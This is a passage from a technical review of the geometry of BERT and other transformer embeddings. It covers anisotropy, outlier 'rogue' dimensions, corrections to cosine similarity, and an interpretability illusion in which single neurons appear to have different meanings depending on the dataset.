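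Their mean cosines were much closer to 0 than Ethayarajh's. They suspect sampling noise, because earlier studies drew as few as 1,000 pairs and they drew 250,000. But sampling noise can't explain a large gap. Even if the cosines of individual pairs had a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 1,000 independent pairs would have a standard error of about 0.01. A more plausible reason is that the two studies used different texts and different versions of BERT.

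### Clusters inside the space

A cloud made of several clusters can be anisotropic as a whole even if each cluster is round. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, argue that this is true of the word vectors in BERT and similar models. They report isolated clusters and low-dimensional curved surfaces, and conclude that isotropy exists in the space at a more local level.

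Rajaee and Pilehvar tested the idea by dividing the embeddings into clusters with k-means, subtracting each cluster's own mean, and computing the partition score of the result. BERT's score was 0.00005 for the original vectors and 0.010 after they subtracted a single overall mean. It rose to 0.125 with six clusters and 0.262 with 20. RoBERTa's score reached 0.603 with 20 clusters. GPT-2's score never rose above about $10^{-40}$, which contradicts what Cai and colleagues found for that model. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that the difference comes from the measure, because Cai and colleagues relied on cosine similarity. Centring a cluster pushes its mean cosine towards 0 whatever its shape.

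The partition score has a similar weakness, because it depends on the size of the cloud. The score is 0.0002 for the stretched set of four points, but 0.79 if we shrink the set to a tenth of its size, although its shape hasn't changed. Subtracting a cluster's mean makes the vectors shorter, so the score could rise even if the clusters were as stretched as the whole cloud.

K-means would also make a cloud without clusters look more isotropic. If we cut a long, thin cloud into 20 short slices and centre each one, the slices are rounder than the whole cloud. A fair control would run the same procedure on random points with BERT's variance spectrum and no clusters. IsoScore would be a better measure for this comparison because it doesn't depend on size.

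Rajaee and Pilehvar examined the clusters and found that most contained punctuation marks, whose vectors reflected the style and structure of their sentences. For example, "A man is crying." and "A woman is dancing." have quite different meanings, but their full stops have similar vectors.

BERT's vectors for a verb group more by tense than by sense. Rajaee and Pilehvar used SemCor to measure distances between occurrences of the same verb. The average was 14.24 for occurrences with the same tense but different senses, and 14.87 for those with the same sense but different tenses. After they removed each cluster's dominant directions, the averages were 10.50 and 10.32, so occurrences with the same sense were now slightly closer, as we would want when comparing meanings. The directions in which BERT's vectors vary most thus contain grammatical information.

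### Rare words and self-attention

One explanation blames the way language models learn to predict words. To predict a token, the model takes the dot product of its final vector $h$ with an output vector $w_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, and converts the results into probabilities $p_v$. A training step of size $\eta$ changes each output vector by

$$\Delta w_v=\eta\,(y_v-p_v)\,h,$$

where $y_v$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The correct token's vector moves towards $h$ and every other vector moves away from it. A rare token is almost never correct, so it keeps moving away from the model's typical $h$. All rare tokens therefore drift in much the same direction.

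Gao and colleagues described this problem in 2019. According to *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021), they attributed it mainly to language modelling combined with weight tying, the use of the same vectors for a model's input and output. Because the vectors are shared, the drift of the output vectors also shifts the input vectors.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested whether rare tokens are the only cause of anisotropy. They measured the mean cosine in models that read and predict characters or bytes, and so have no large vocabulary with rare entries. These models were also anisotropic, and seemed more so than character-based models that predict words or word pieces. Speech models had a mean cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most image transformers were anisotropic in some layers,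 but MiT seemed isotropic and ViT had a low mean cosine in every layer. Most convolutional networks, which have no attention, were isotropic.

This is good evidence that rare tokens are not the whole explanation. Godey and colleagues suggest that self-attention itself contributes. They added the same random vector to all the inputs of a single untrained BERT layer, and the outputs were always slightly more similar to each other than the inputs were. As the added vector grew longer, attention also became sharper, meaning each token's weight was more concentrated on a few others.

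Godey and colleagues then tracked MultiBERT, a reproduction of BERT with saved copies from different stages of training. An attention head computes a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_j$ for each token, and token $i$ attends to token $j$ according to $q_i\cdot k_j$. During training, the average query and average key of nearly every head came to point in the same or opposite directions. Their dot product grew in magnitude, and attention became sharper. They conclude that this drift helps attention focus.

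The growing dot product of the averages can't by itself have this effect. If we write each query and key as an average plus a remainder, $q_i=\bar q+q_i'$ and $k_j=\bar k+k_j'$, then

$$q_i\cdot k_j=\bar q\cdot\bar k+q_i'\cdot\bar k+\bar q\cdot k_j'+q_i'\cdot k_j'.$$

For a given token $i$, the terms $\bar q\cdot\bar k$ and $q_i'\cdot\bar k$ are the same for every $j$. Token $i$'s attention weights depend only on the differences between its scores for different $j$, so both terms cancel. A larger average query can still sharpen attention through $\bar q\cdot k_j'$, by favouring the same few keys for all tokens. To support their account, Godey and colleagues would need to measure this term rather than $\bar q\cdot\bar k$. They acknowledge that they have found correlations, not causes.

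The title's claim that anisotropy is "inherent" to self-attention is too strong. Ethayarajh found anisotropy in every layer of ELMo above the input, and ELMo has no self-attention. MiT has self-attention but little anisotropy, and Machina and Mercer (2024) report other transformer models without anisotropy. Self-attention may make a high mean cosine more likely, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

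### Whether anisotropy does harm

If all embeddings contain the same shift, unrelated words look alike to cosine similarity. That makes the raw numbers hard to interpret, but it need not change which words are most similar. Let two vectors be $m+a$ and $m+b$, where the shared part $m$ is perpendicular to both remainders and the remainders have the same length $r$. Their cosine is

$$\frac{\|m\|^2+a\cdot b}{\|m\|^2+r^2},$$

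which rises with $a\cdot b$. A larger $m$ compresses all the cosines into a narrower range but keeps their order. Stretching is potentially more harmful, because a few directions with large variance can outweigh all the others in the dot product.

A recent study of sentence vectors supports this. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models, including BERT, and seven datasets. An encoder counted as crowded if a single coordinate accounted for more than 1% of the total variance. An even spread across 768 dimensions would give each coordinate 0.13%.

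The best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with human labels by an average of only 0.001 on the ten encoders with well-spread variance, but by 0.055 on the nine crowded ones. A measure that compares only the rank order of the coordinates gained 0.053 on the crowded encoders, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best of many alternatives. Removing the dominant directions from crowded encoders restored most of the lost correlation for cosine. As Parupudi notes, this also removes any other information in those directions, so it doesn't isolate the cause. The gains are modest in absolute terms but large relative to cosine's low scores on these encoders.

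Less anisotropic vectors also do better on other similarity tests. On the STS benchmark, for which people rated how close pairs of sentences are in meaning, BERT-base's vectors had a correlation with the ratings of 47.4 on a scale up to 100. Removing the dominant directions of the whole space raised it to 65.5, and removing those of each cluster raised it to 66.0. Rajaee and Pilehvar chose the settings on the development part of the same benchmark, but that is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. On the 2015 edition of a related test, however, the score rose only from 62.9 to 64.4.

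The benefit was smaller for classification. Rajaee and Pilehvar trained a small neural network on BERT's vectors for six tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether a sentence is grammatical. The average score rose from 61.2 to 62.1 with the global correction and to 63.2 with the cluster-based one. Training can already compensate for a shift and reduce the weight on dominant directions, so the corrections help less. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models* (2022) evaluated several methods for making transformers more isotropic and found no consistent improvement across models and tasks.

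Anisotropy evidently isn't a defect that always needs repair, and some results even favour it. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh, 2024) cites three relevant studies. Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) found that highly anisotropic vectors can produce high-quality clusters of texts. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) found that encouraging anisotropy during fine-tuning improved results on a wide range of tasks. In the third study, enforcing isotropy made a model worse at sentence similarity when researchers fine-tuned it for that task.

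Mickus and colleagues attribute the mixed evidence to differences between tasks. Ranking sentences by similarity requires smooth differences, while classification benefits from tight, separate clusters. They argue that a cloud of vectors can't both be isotropic and contain well-defined clusters, because isotropy requires all distances to be large and clusters require some to be small. To test this, they adjusted sentence and word vectors to fit the labels of four classification tasks. As the silhouette score, which measures how well the clusters are separated, rose, IsoScore, which measures isotropy, fell, with correlations between -0.81 and -0.98.

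However, their general claim is false. Four tight clusters at $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ have equal variance in both directions, so their IsoScore is 1, and their silhouette score is also close to 1. Isotropy depends on how the variance is divided between directions, not on the size of the distances. Mickus and colleagues mention that their derivation leaves out the denominator of the cosine, which accounts for the cloud's overall size.

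A narrower version of the claim is true. If every point collapses onto the centre of its class, $c$ classes occupy at most $c-1$ dimensions, and the IsoScore in $n$ dimensions is at most $(c-2)/(n-1)$. This limit is 0 for two classes and about 0.06 for 45 parts of speech in BERT-base's 768 dimensions. A classifier with few labels therefore pushes the vectors towards anisotropy, and forcing them to use all dimensions equally works against the classifier.

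## A few coordinates that decide cosine similarity

A cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so researchers can measure how much each coordinate contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did this for BERT-base and three other language models in *All Bark and No Bite*. In BERT's second-to-last layer, one of the 768 coordinates contributed almost nine tenths of the average similarity between random words. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions, and argue that a handful of them, rather than the space as a whole, produce the high mean cosine behind Ethayarajh's narrow cone.

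### One term for each coordinate

For two vectors $u$ and $v$, coordinate $i$ contributes

$$\frac{u_iv_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

and the 768 contributions add up to the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and divided it by the mean cosine. If all coordinates contributed equally, each would have a share of 0.13%.

A coordinate can contribute a large share of the average cosine similarity without determining which pairs are similar. They therefore removed the coordinate with the largest share, recomputed every pair's cosine from the other 767, and squared the correlation between the old and new values. The result, $r^2$, is the proportion of the variation in the original similarities that the remaining coordinates explain.

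| BERT-base layer | Mean cosine | Largest coordinate's share | $r^2$ without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.066 | 15.9% | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.154 | 54.1% | 0.894 |
| 2 | 0.224 | 79.0% | 0.580 |
| 6 | 0.382 | 79.2% | 0.343 |
| 10 | 0.396 | 81.7% | 0.119 |
| 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 |
| 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 0.213 |

In layer 11, the largest coordinate contributes 0.447 of the mean cosine of 0.506, and the next largest contributes only 0.3% of the mean. The other 767 coordinates explain less than 5% of the variation in cosine, so ranking pairs of words by cosine in this layer mostly means ranking them by a single number per word.

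The other transformers had rogue dimensions too. In layer 11 of XLNet, one coordinate supplied 99.6% of a mean cosine of 0.981. In the same layer of GPT-2, three coordinates of about equal size together supplied 81% of the mean cosine. Word2Vec, which gives each word a fixed vector, had no rogue dimensions. Its largest coordinate supplied 3.1% of a mean cosine of 0.130, and $r^2$ without it was 0.998.

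In BERT, Euclidean distance is less sensitive to a few coordinates than cosine similarity is. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinate with the highest variance, the remaining ones explained 43% of the variation in distances in layer 11 and 99% in layer 12. Their results for the other models are less certain. The figures for RoBERTa and XLNet are the same for distance as for cosine in every layer, which is probably a copying error. The effects of removing three coordinates also match those of removing five to three decimals in every layer of all four transformers. BERT's figures for removing a single coordinate show no such signs of error.

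### A large coordinate and a varying one

An artificial example shows how one coordinate can have so much influence. Suppose 767 coordinates are independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the last coordinate always equals 28. The dot product of two such vectors is about $28^2=784$, because the noise terms mostly cancel, and each squared length is about $784+767=1551$. The expected cosine is therefore about $784/1551=0.51$, as in BERT's layer 11. Without the last coordinate, the expected cosine is about 0.

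The last coordinate accounts for all of the average similarity, but it adds the same amount to every pair, so it doesn't affect which pairs are most similar. The noise still explains about 80% of the variation in similarity between pairs, and small differences in length explain most of the rest.

Now suppose that the coordinate is 28 for half of the tokens and 14 for the other half. There are three kinds of pairs:

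- Both tokens have 28: $784/1551=0.51$
- One has 28 and the other 14: $392/\sqrt{1551\times963}=0.32$
- Both have 14: $196/963=0.20$

The noise typically changes these values by only 0.02 or 0.03, so the other 767 coordinates explain about 4% of the variation, close to the 4.6% in BERT.

The two values differ by only 14, and the coordinate accounts for just 6% of the cloud's total variance. It matters so much because its mean is also far from zero. If we write its value in two vectors as $m+a$ and $m+b$, where $m$ is the mean, the product is

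$$(m+a)(m+b)=m^2+m(a+b)+ab.$$

The term $m^2$ is the same for every pair. The term $ab$ is positive when two tokens deviate from the mean in the same direction, as a measure of similarity should be. But $m(a+b)$ increases with the tokens' values, whether or not those values match. Here $m=21$ and the deviations are 7 or -7, so $m(a+b)$ is 294, 0 or -294, while $ab$ is only 49 or -49. Two tokens that both have 14 therefore score lower than a mismatched pair.

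The shift changes the order of the cosines here because it lies along the same coordinate as the variation.

If the coordinate were instead 28 for half of the tokens and -28 for the other half, the cosine would be about 0.51 for pairs with the same sign and about -0.51 for pairs with opposite signs. The coordinate would still dominate the cosine without raising its mean, as in a stretched cloud centred on the origin.

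### What happens when the coordinates are removed

A coordinate's influence on cosine similarity depends only on its size, but BERT multiplies coordinates by learned weights, so a large coordinate can have little effect on the model's predictions. To measure each coordinate's effect, Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate in one layer to zero for all tokens. They then calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's original and new word probabilities, averaged over 10,000 predictions. They repeated this for every coordinate in the last four layers.

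The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had a weaker effect on the models' predictions. Removing them in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet changed the predictions very little. The gap was smaller in BERT's last layer, and Timkey and van Schijndel note that these rogue dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary dimensions did.

The comparison used each coordinate's share of the total effect on predictions, which is a demanding standard. If one coordinate affected predictions 100 times as much as each of the other 767, its share would still be only 12%, whereas the largest coordinate contributes 69% of the mean cosine in BERT's last layer. The result shows that cosine exaggerates the importance of these coordinates, but BERT could still rely on them heavily.

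Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found that it does. They studied layer normalisation, the step that ends each of BERT's layers. For each token, it computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the vector's coordinates $x_i$, and returns

$$y_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta_i.$$

The scaling factor $\gamma_i$ and the bias $\beta_i$ are learned and the same for all tokens. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for coordinates where both were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. They found two in BERT-base, coordinates 308 and 381.

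They then set $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ to zero for these two coordinates in all 12 layers, which changes only 48 parameters out of 110 million. BERT's loss on masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, so the typical probability of the right word fell from about 10% to 1%. Disabling two random coordinates instead gave a loss of 2.31. In fine-tuned versions of BERT, disabling the two outliers lowered the score by 27.9 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 44.1 points on rating how similar two sentences are.

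These results are compatible with those of Timkey and van Schijndel, who changed one late layer at a time. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the coordinates only in the last layer, the model still worked, and the damage grew as they included earlier layers. Also, Timkey and van Schijndel found the extreme mismatches in GPT-2 and XLNet, not in BERT.

Setting a normally large coordinate to zero is also a drastic change. In the example where the last coordinate always equals 28, that coordinate gives no information about the token, but setting it to zero would still disturb the next normalisation. The vector's standard deviation would fall from 1.42 to 1.00, so all other coordinates would come out 42% larger. Replacing the coordinate with its average would better test whether BERT needs the information in it.

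Another experiment by Kovaleva and colleagues suggests that BERT can learn to do without these coordinates. When they disabled both before fine-tuning, the model lost at most 2.9 points on any task. The damage in the main experiment therefore seems to come partly from disabling the coordinates suddenly.

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, tested whether a single coordinate is enough to perform a task. They fine-tuned eight models on five tasks with two possible answers, then chose an answer by checking whether the coordinate with the highest variance across sentence vectors was above or below a threshold. On average, this rule scored 79.7 in GPT-2, compared with 81.9 for the full model, and 69.4 in BERT, compared with 83.6.

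In BERT, a smaller outlier coordinate can work better than the largest one. When the task was to decide whether a sentence answers a question, using only the largest outlier lowered the score by more than 20%, while using only the fifth largest lowered it by 0.56%. Rudman and colleagues count every coordinate with at least five times the average variance as an outlier, and they found 62 different ones in BERT across tasks and training runs.

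Fine-tuning trains the whole network to separate the two answers, so it can encode the distinction in a coordinate that previously had nothing to do with the task. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what outliers can contain after fine-tuning than of what they contain in the original BERT. Rudman and colleagues also report that coordinates with more variance classify better. Part of this difference could come from the threshold search, whose steps of 0.5 were coarse for coordinates that vary little.

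### Where the coordinates come from

Layer normalisation can produce both kinds of rogue dimension. A large bias $\beta_i$ adds the same amount to coordinate $i$ of every token, which shifts the cloud. A large scaling factor $\gamma_i$ magnifies the differences between tokens along that coordinate. The formula doesn't explain why training produces outliers in particular coordinates, and their positions seem arbitrary. Kovaleva and colleagues found that two published copies of BERT-base have outliers at different coordinates.

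Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, trace the outliers to the learned position vectors. In their copy of BERT-base, coordinate 557 had the lowest value of all 768 coordinates in 96.6% of contextual embeddings. It is also the lowest in the learned vector for the first position of the input, but not in the vectors for other positions. They suggest that layer normalisation, whose parameters all tokens share, then spreads the outlier to every token.

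They support this with a linear probe that predicts a token's position. They measured each coordinate's contribution as the size of its value times its weight in the probe, and the outlier contributed more than the average coordinate. But they trained the probe without an offset. A coordinate with a large, nearly constant value can take the place of the missing offset, so it could contribute a lot even if it held no information about position.

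In a second, more direct experiment, they trained RoBERTa-base from scratch, once with position vectors and once without. Only the model with position vectors developed an outlier. However, the model without them couldn't use word order and was a very poor language model. Its perplexity, roughly the number of words it was choosing between, was 354, compared with 4.3 for the normal model. It may have lacked an outlier because it had learned so little.

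Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed selected weights in BERT's input vectors, including those for position, and the distortion in later layers remained. Position vectors could still have caused the outliers during training, but the trained model doesn't need them to produce the outliers.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, propose token frequency as a different cause. In BERT-base, the size of coordinates 308 and 381 correlated with how often a token occurs in text like BERT's training data, much more strongly than the size of random coordinates did. The correlation was strongest in the early layers for 308 and in the middle layers for 381.

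The outliers also affected attention. In one example, many attention heads in layer 10 directed most tokens' attention to the same few targets, and this pattern disappeared when Puccetti and colleagues disabled the outliers. Across 1,500 passages, tokens with large values in these coordinates tended to receive more attention from all the others. These targets are often separators and punctuation marks, which are very frequent. Puccetti and colleagues hypothesize that losing the pattern could explain some of the damage to BERT's predictions.

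To test whether token frequency causes the outliers, researchers trained three smaller versions of BERT from scratch. The first version's training text had a separator after every sentence, and the second's had about a tenth as many. For the third, they replaced many common tokens with random rare ones. They then fine-tuned each version to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and disabled the most harmful outlier.

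| Training text | Full model | Without its most harmful outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| Common tokens partly replaced | 76.8 | 74.4 |

The third row supports the frequency explanation, because a flatter distribution of tokens left only a mild outlier. The second row is harder to reconcile with it. If frequent separators helped create the outliers, removing most of the separators should have made the outliers less important, but disabling the main outlier did far more damage. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that the model relied more on that outlier because it had only one. Each condition is a single training run, and they acknowledge that the altered text also made the third model worse overall.

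They also found outliers in an image transformer, whose inputs don't come from a vocabulary of common and rare tokens, so word frequency can't be the only cause. They think both position and frequency may play a role, since the two coordinates affect different layers.

### Position and frequency in similarity scores

The values of these coordinates depend on things other than meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the coordinate with the highest variance in each layer. Full stops and the first token of the input often had typical values clearly different from those of all other tokens. In layers 2 to 11 of RoBERTa, pairs of tokens in the first position had an average cosine above 0.99, while pairs in other positions averaged 0.564. Moving words to a different place in the input can therefore change the results of a study that compares them by cosine.

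The marker for the first or second passage can have a similar effect. Mickus and colleagues show how it could survive to BERT's last layer. Each part of a layer adds its result to the vector it received, so the marker vector $s$ remains in the sum. Layer normalisation then multiplies coordinate $i$ of this remaining part by $\gamma_i/\sigma$. After $L$ normalisations, the part is

$$s_i\prod_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\gamma_i^{(l)}}{\sigma^{(l)}}.$$

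Repeated multiplication can concentrate a small difference in a few coordinates. BERT-base has 24 normalisations after the input layer. If each one multiplied one coordinate by 1.1 and another by 0.9, and the two started equal, the first would end up 123 times as large as the second. These factors are invented, but they show how position could become a rogue dimension without a large difference at the start.

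The formula doesn't prove that the marker affects the final vector. Every layer receives $s$ as input, so the rest of the vector also depends on $s$ and could cancel this part. Only measurements can show whether it does.

Word frequency also affects cosine similarity. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared cosines between BERT embeddings with human judgements. Even after controlling for the number of senses and other factors, they found that cosine underestimated the similarity of frequent words, both to other occurrences of the same word and to other words. They conjecture that this happens because frequent and rare words occupy regions of different shapes, and give a formal argument for the two-dimensional case.

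Mickus and colleagues found a result consistent with this, although they used Euclidean distance. In BERT-large's last layer, 25.9% of tokens were closer to another word's average vector than to their own word's. This happened more often for frequent words and for words with many dictionary definitions. If occurrences of frequent words are more spread out, two occurrences of the same frequent word will usually look less similar than they should.

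### Ways to correct the similarities

There are several ways to reduce the influence of rogue dimensions before computing a cosine. Let $\mu$ now be the average of all embeddings, and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of coordinate $i$ across tokens. Let $p_k$ be the principal directions and $\lambda_k$ the variances along them. The last column of the table shows how much the rogue coordinate contributes to a cosine in the example with values of 28 and 14.

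| Correction | New vector | Contribution in the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | $h$ | 0.51, 0.32 or 0.20 |
| Subtract the mean | $h-\mu$ | 0.06 or -0.06 |
| Standardise | $(h_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$ for each coordinate | 0.001 or -0.001 |
| Remove top $D$ components | $(h-\mu)-\sum_{k=1}^{D}\bigl(p_k\cdot(h-\mu)\bigr)p_k$ | 0 |
| Whiten | $p_k\cdot(h-\mu)/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ for each direction | 0.001 or -0.001 |
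| Use ranks | rank of $h_i$ within its own vector | 0.004 for every pair |

Subtracting the mean is not enough in the example. The coordinate's remaining contribution looks small, but so is the noise, so the coordinate still accounts for about three quarters of the variation between pairs. Standardising gives every coordinate the same variance. Whitening gives every principal direction the same variance and removes correlations between coordinates, but it magnifies directions with hardly any variance, which may be mostly noise. Replacing values with their ranks removes the difference between 28 and 14, because each is the highest value in its vector. Ranks also don't require statistics from other vectors.

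Timkey and van Schijndel compared most of these corrections on four sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. Standardising worked best and improved the match with the ratings everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Using ranks helped in every layer of every model, though often by less. Removing the top seven components was usually effective but failed in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Subtracting the mean failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have exceptionally high variance.

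After correction, the later layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones, or better. Other researchers had concluded that the last layers lose general information about meaning because they specialise in the training task. At least for these word ratings, the last layers still contained that information, but uncorrected cosine similarity didn't show it.

Luo and colleagues used the simplest correction, setting the outlier to zero in the finished vectors. The table shows BERT-base's results in the best layer before and after the correction. Scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, except for the Word-in-Context test. The task in that test is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the score is the percentage of right answers.

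| Test | Original | Outlier set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| STS benchmark | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| SICK relatedness | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| STS 2013 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| STS 2015 | 61.2 | 67.0 |
| Word-in-Context | 67.5 | 68.4 |

The gains from zeroing range from substantial to negligible. The gain on Word-in-Context is weak evidence, because Luo and colleagues chose the best layer and similarity threshold using the same 5,428 pairs on which they report results. Even after zeroing, BERT did worse than averages of GloVe's fixed word vectors on four of the five STS tests from 2012 to 2016. When Luo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the vectors to judge sentiment, the outlier made almost no difference, presumably because the classifier could learn to ignore it. They used zeroing only to illustrate the problem, and they recommend more systematic methods such as whitening.

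In Parupudi's June 2026 comparison, rank measures beat cosine only on crowded encoders. The largest coordinate's share of the variance predicted the gain better than the mean cosine did. The sentence vectors of E5-large, an encoder trained for similarity search, have a mean cosine of 0.70, but no coordinate has more than 0.2% of the variance, and rank measures don't help. GPT-2's largest coordinate has 41% of the variance, and the best alternative to cosine raised its rank correlation by 0.148.

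BERT-base only just counts as crowded, because its largest coordinate holds 1.5% of the variance and the cut-off is 1%. Crowded encoders gain 0.055 on average, but GPT-2 raises that average, so it is not a good estimate for BERT. Multilingual BERT, at 0.5%, isn't crowded. Parupudi also averaged the token vectors in each sentence for these models, which may weaken the effect of a coordinate that mainly separates full stops and first tokens from other tokens.

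Parupudi compared removing dominant directions with removing random ones. On the nine encoders with concentrated variance, removing the top ten directions raised cosine's average correlation with human labels from 0.324 to 0.417 and shrank the advantage of the best alternative by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. On the other ten encoders, removing the top directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, so these directions can contain useful information. It therefore makes sense to measure the variances before correcting anything. But a coordinate's share of the variance doesn't reflect its mean. In the example with 28 and 14, a coordinate with 6% of the variance decided nearly all the differences between pairs, mainly because its mean was so large.

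### Ethayarajh's measurements without the rogue dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's analysis on BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, before and after removing the five coordinates that contributed most to the mean cosine in each layer. Before the removal, all four models were highly anisotropic. Afterwards, the mean cosine was similar across models and layers, and never above 0.25.

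Removing the coordinates that contribute most to the mean cosine is bound to lower it, but the size of the drop depends on the model. In Word2Vec, the top three coordinates together contribute less than 8% of the mean cosine, so removing them would change it little.

The cone is therefore a poor description of BERT's space as a whole. In layer 11, the largest coordinate accounts for nearly all of the shared direction. The mean cosine over the other 767 coordinates is still positive, so a slight common tilt remains. I estimate this cosine at about 0.11, assuming the largest coordinate makes up a similar part of every vector's length.

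Ethayarajh's other conclusions also change. He had found that a word's occurrences become less alike in later layers, and that in some layers of GPT-2 they were no more alike than random words. Without the five coordinates, occurrences of the same word were clearly more similar than random words in every layer of all four models. The similarity between words in the same sentence rose steadily with depth, whereas Ethayarajh had found it tended to fall in BERT.

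Luo and colleagues also found higher self-similarity in BERT and RoBERTa after setting the outliers to zero. Part of that increase comes from the correction they used. Like Ethayarajh, they subtracted the mean cosine of random words, which overcorrects most where that mean is high. The low values Ethayarajh reported for later layers therefore reflect both the rogue dimensions and the way he corrected for them.

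## A neuron whose meaning changes with the dataset

Most of BERT's 768 coordinates lack the extreme values of rogue dimensions, and researchers have tried to find out what these ordinary coordinates represent. A common method is to run many sentences through the model, sort them by one coordinate's value and read the ones at the top. If those sentences have something in common, the coordinate seems to detect it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT-base in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They found convincing patterns, but the patterns changed depending on which collection of text they used.

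### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi and colleagues call each coordinate a neuron and its value the neuron's activation. Their main example is neuron 221 in the last layer. The questions from the website Quora that activated it most asked what a song means, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Someone who saw only these questions would conclude that the neuron detects song titles, or perhaps this way of asking a question.

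The Wikipedia sentences that activated the neuron most strongly began with dates. One described an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940, and another described a football club's plans for a stadium in 2006. In novels, the strongest activations came from sentences about characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

The neuron could still have a single meaning that none of these descriptions captures. For example, all nine published sentences contain names, though that may be a coincidence, since names are common in Wikipedia and novels.

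### Neurons and random directions

The four collections contained 624,712 sentences: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 items from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. Bolukbasi and colleagues represented each sentence by the last-layer vector of the special marker at the start of the input.

A neuron's activation is the dot product of this vector with a vector $v$ that has a 1 at the neuron's coordinate and 0 everywhere else. Sentences can be sorted by their dot product with any other $v$, so the researchers also tried random directions. A random direction mixes all 768 coordinates and is nearly perpendicular to each neuron's axis, so it is a good control for the idea that single neurons have special meanings. The shift that inflates cosine similarity does not change the order of the sentences,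 because it adds the same constant to every sentence's dot product with $v$.

The researchers then judged sets of ten sentences. Each set was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. Two annotators checked each set for a property that at least three sentences shared, either in content, such as sport, or in form, such as length. They knew which collection the sentences came from but not which type of set they were reading.

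| Ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

The top sentences clearly had more in common than random ones, but single neurons were no more meaningful than arbitrary directions. If each neuron stood for one concept, a random direction would mix hundreds of concepts, and we would expect its top sentences to have less in common than a neuron's.

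The samples of 25 and 33 sets are so small that a true difference of up to about 20 percentage points could have gone unnoticed. A few neurons may also be exceptional. Kovaleva and colleagues found two outlier coordinates in BERT-base, and a random sample of 25 neurons has only about a 6% chance of including at least one of them.

Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the collections, after merging descriptions that meant the same thing. How many neurons this average covers is unclear. Judging 25 neurons in all four collections would have produced 100 sets, but the results list only 25 sets across the four. The average therefore comes either from a handful of neurons or from annotations that the results leave out.

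Another limitation is that the experiment uses the start marker's vector. BERT's training uses this marker's final vector to predict whether one passage followed another, and does not directly train it to summarise a sentence. The vectors of ordinary words might behave differently. The full experiment also covers only the last layer, although an informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested the same thing happens there.

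### Why any direction can seem meaningful

Arbitrary directions can produce convincing patterns. Suppose the sentences of one collection form six tight clusters, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and each cluster has its own topic. Songs are at 0 degrees, films at 60, cooking at 120, and so on. If we sort the sentences by their position along an arrow that points at 20 degrees, the songs are at 0.94 ($\cos 20°$), the films are at 0.77 ($\cos 40°$), and the other topics are farther back. The top ten sentences are therefore all about songs.

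An arrow at 50 degrees would give ten sentences about films. The top ten sentences for almost every arrow share a single topic, although none of the arrows is special. If a second collection lies elsewhere in the space and has a cluster of dated events at 0 degrees from its own centre, the top sentences there for the arrow at 20 degrees will be about dated events.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept:

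- A global concept becomes steadily more frequent along some direction, wherever in the space one starts.
- A dataset-level concept also has such a direction, but only within the region where one collection's sentences lie.
- A local concept forms a cluster and has no direction along which it becomes steadily more frequent.

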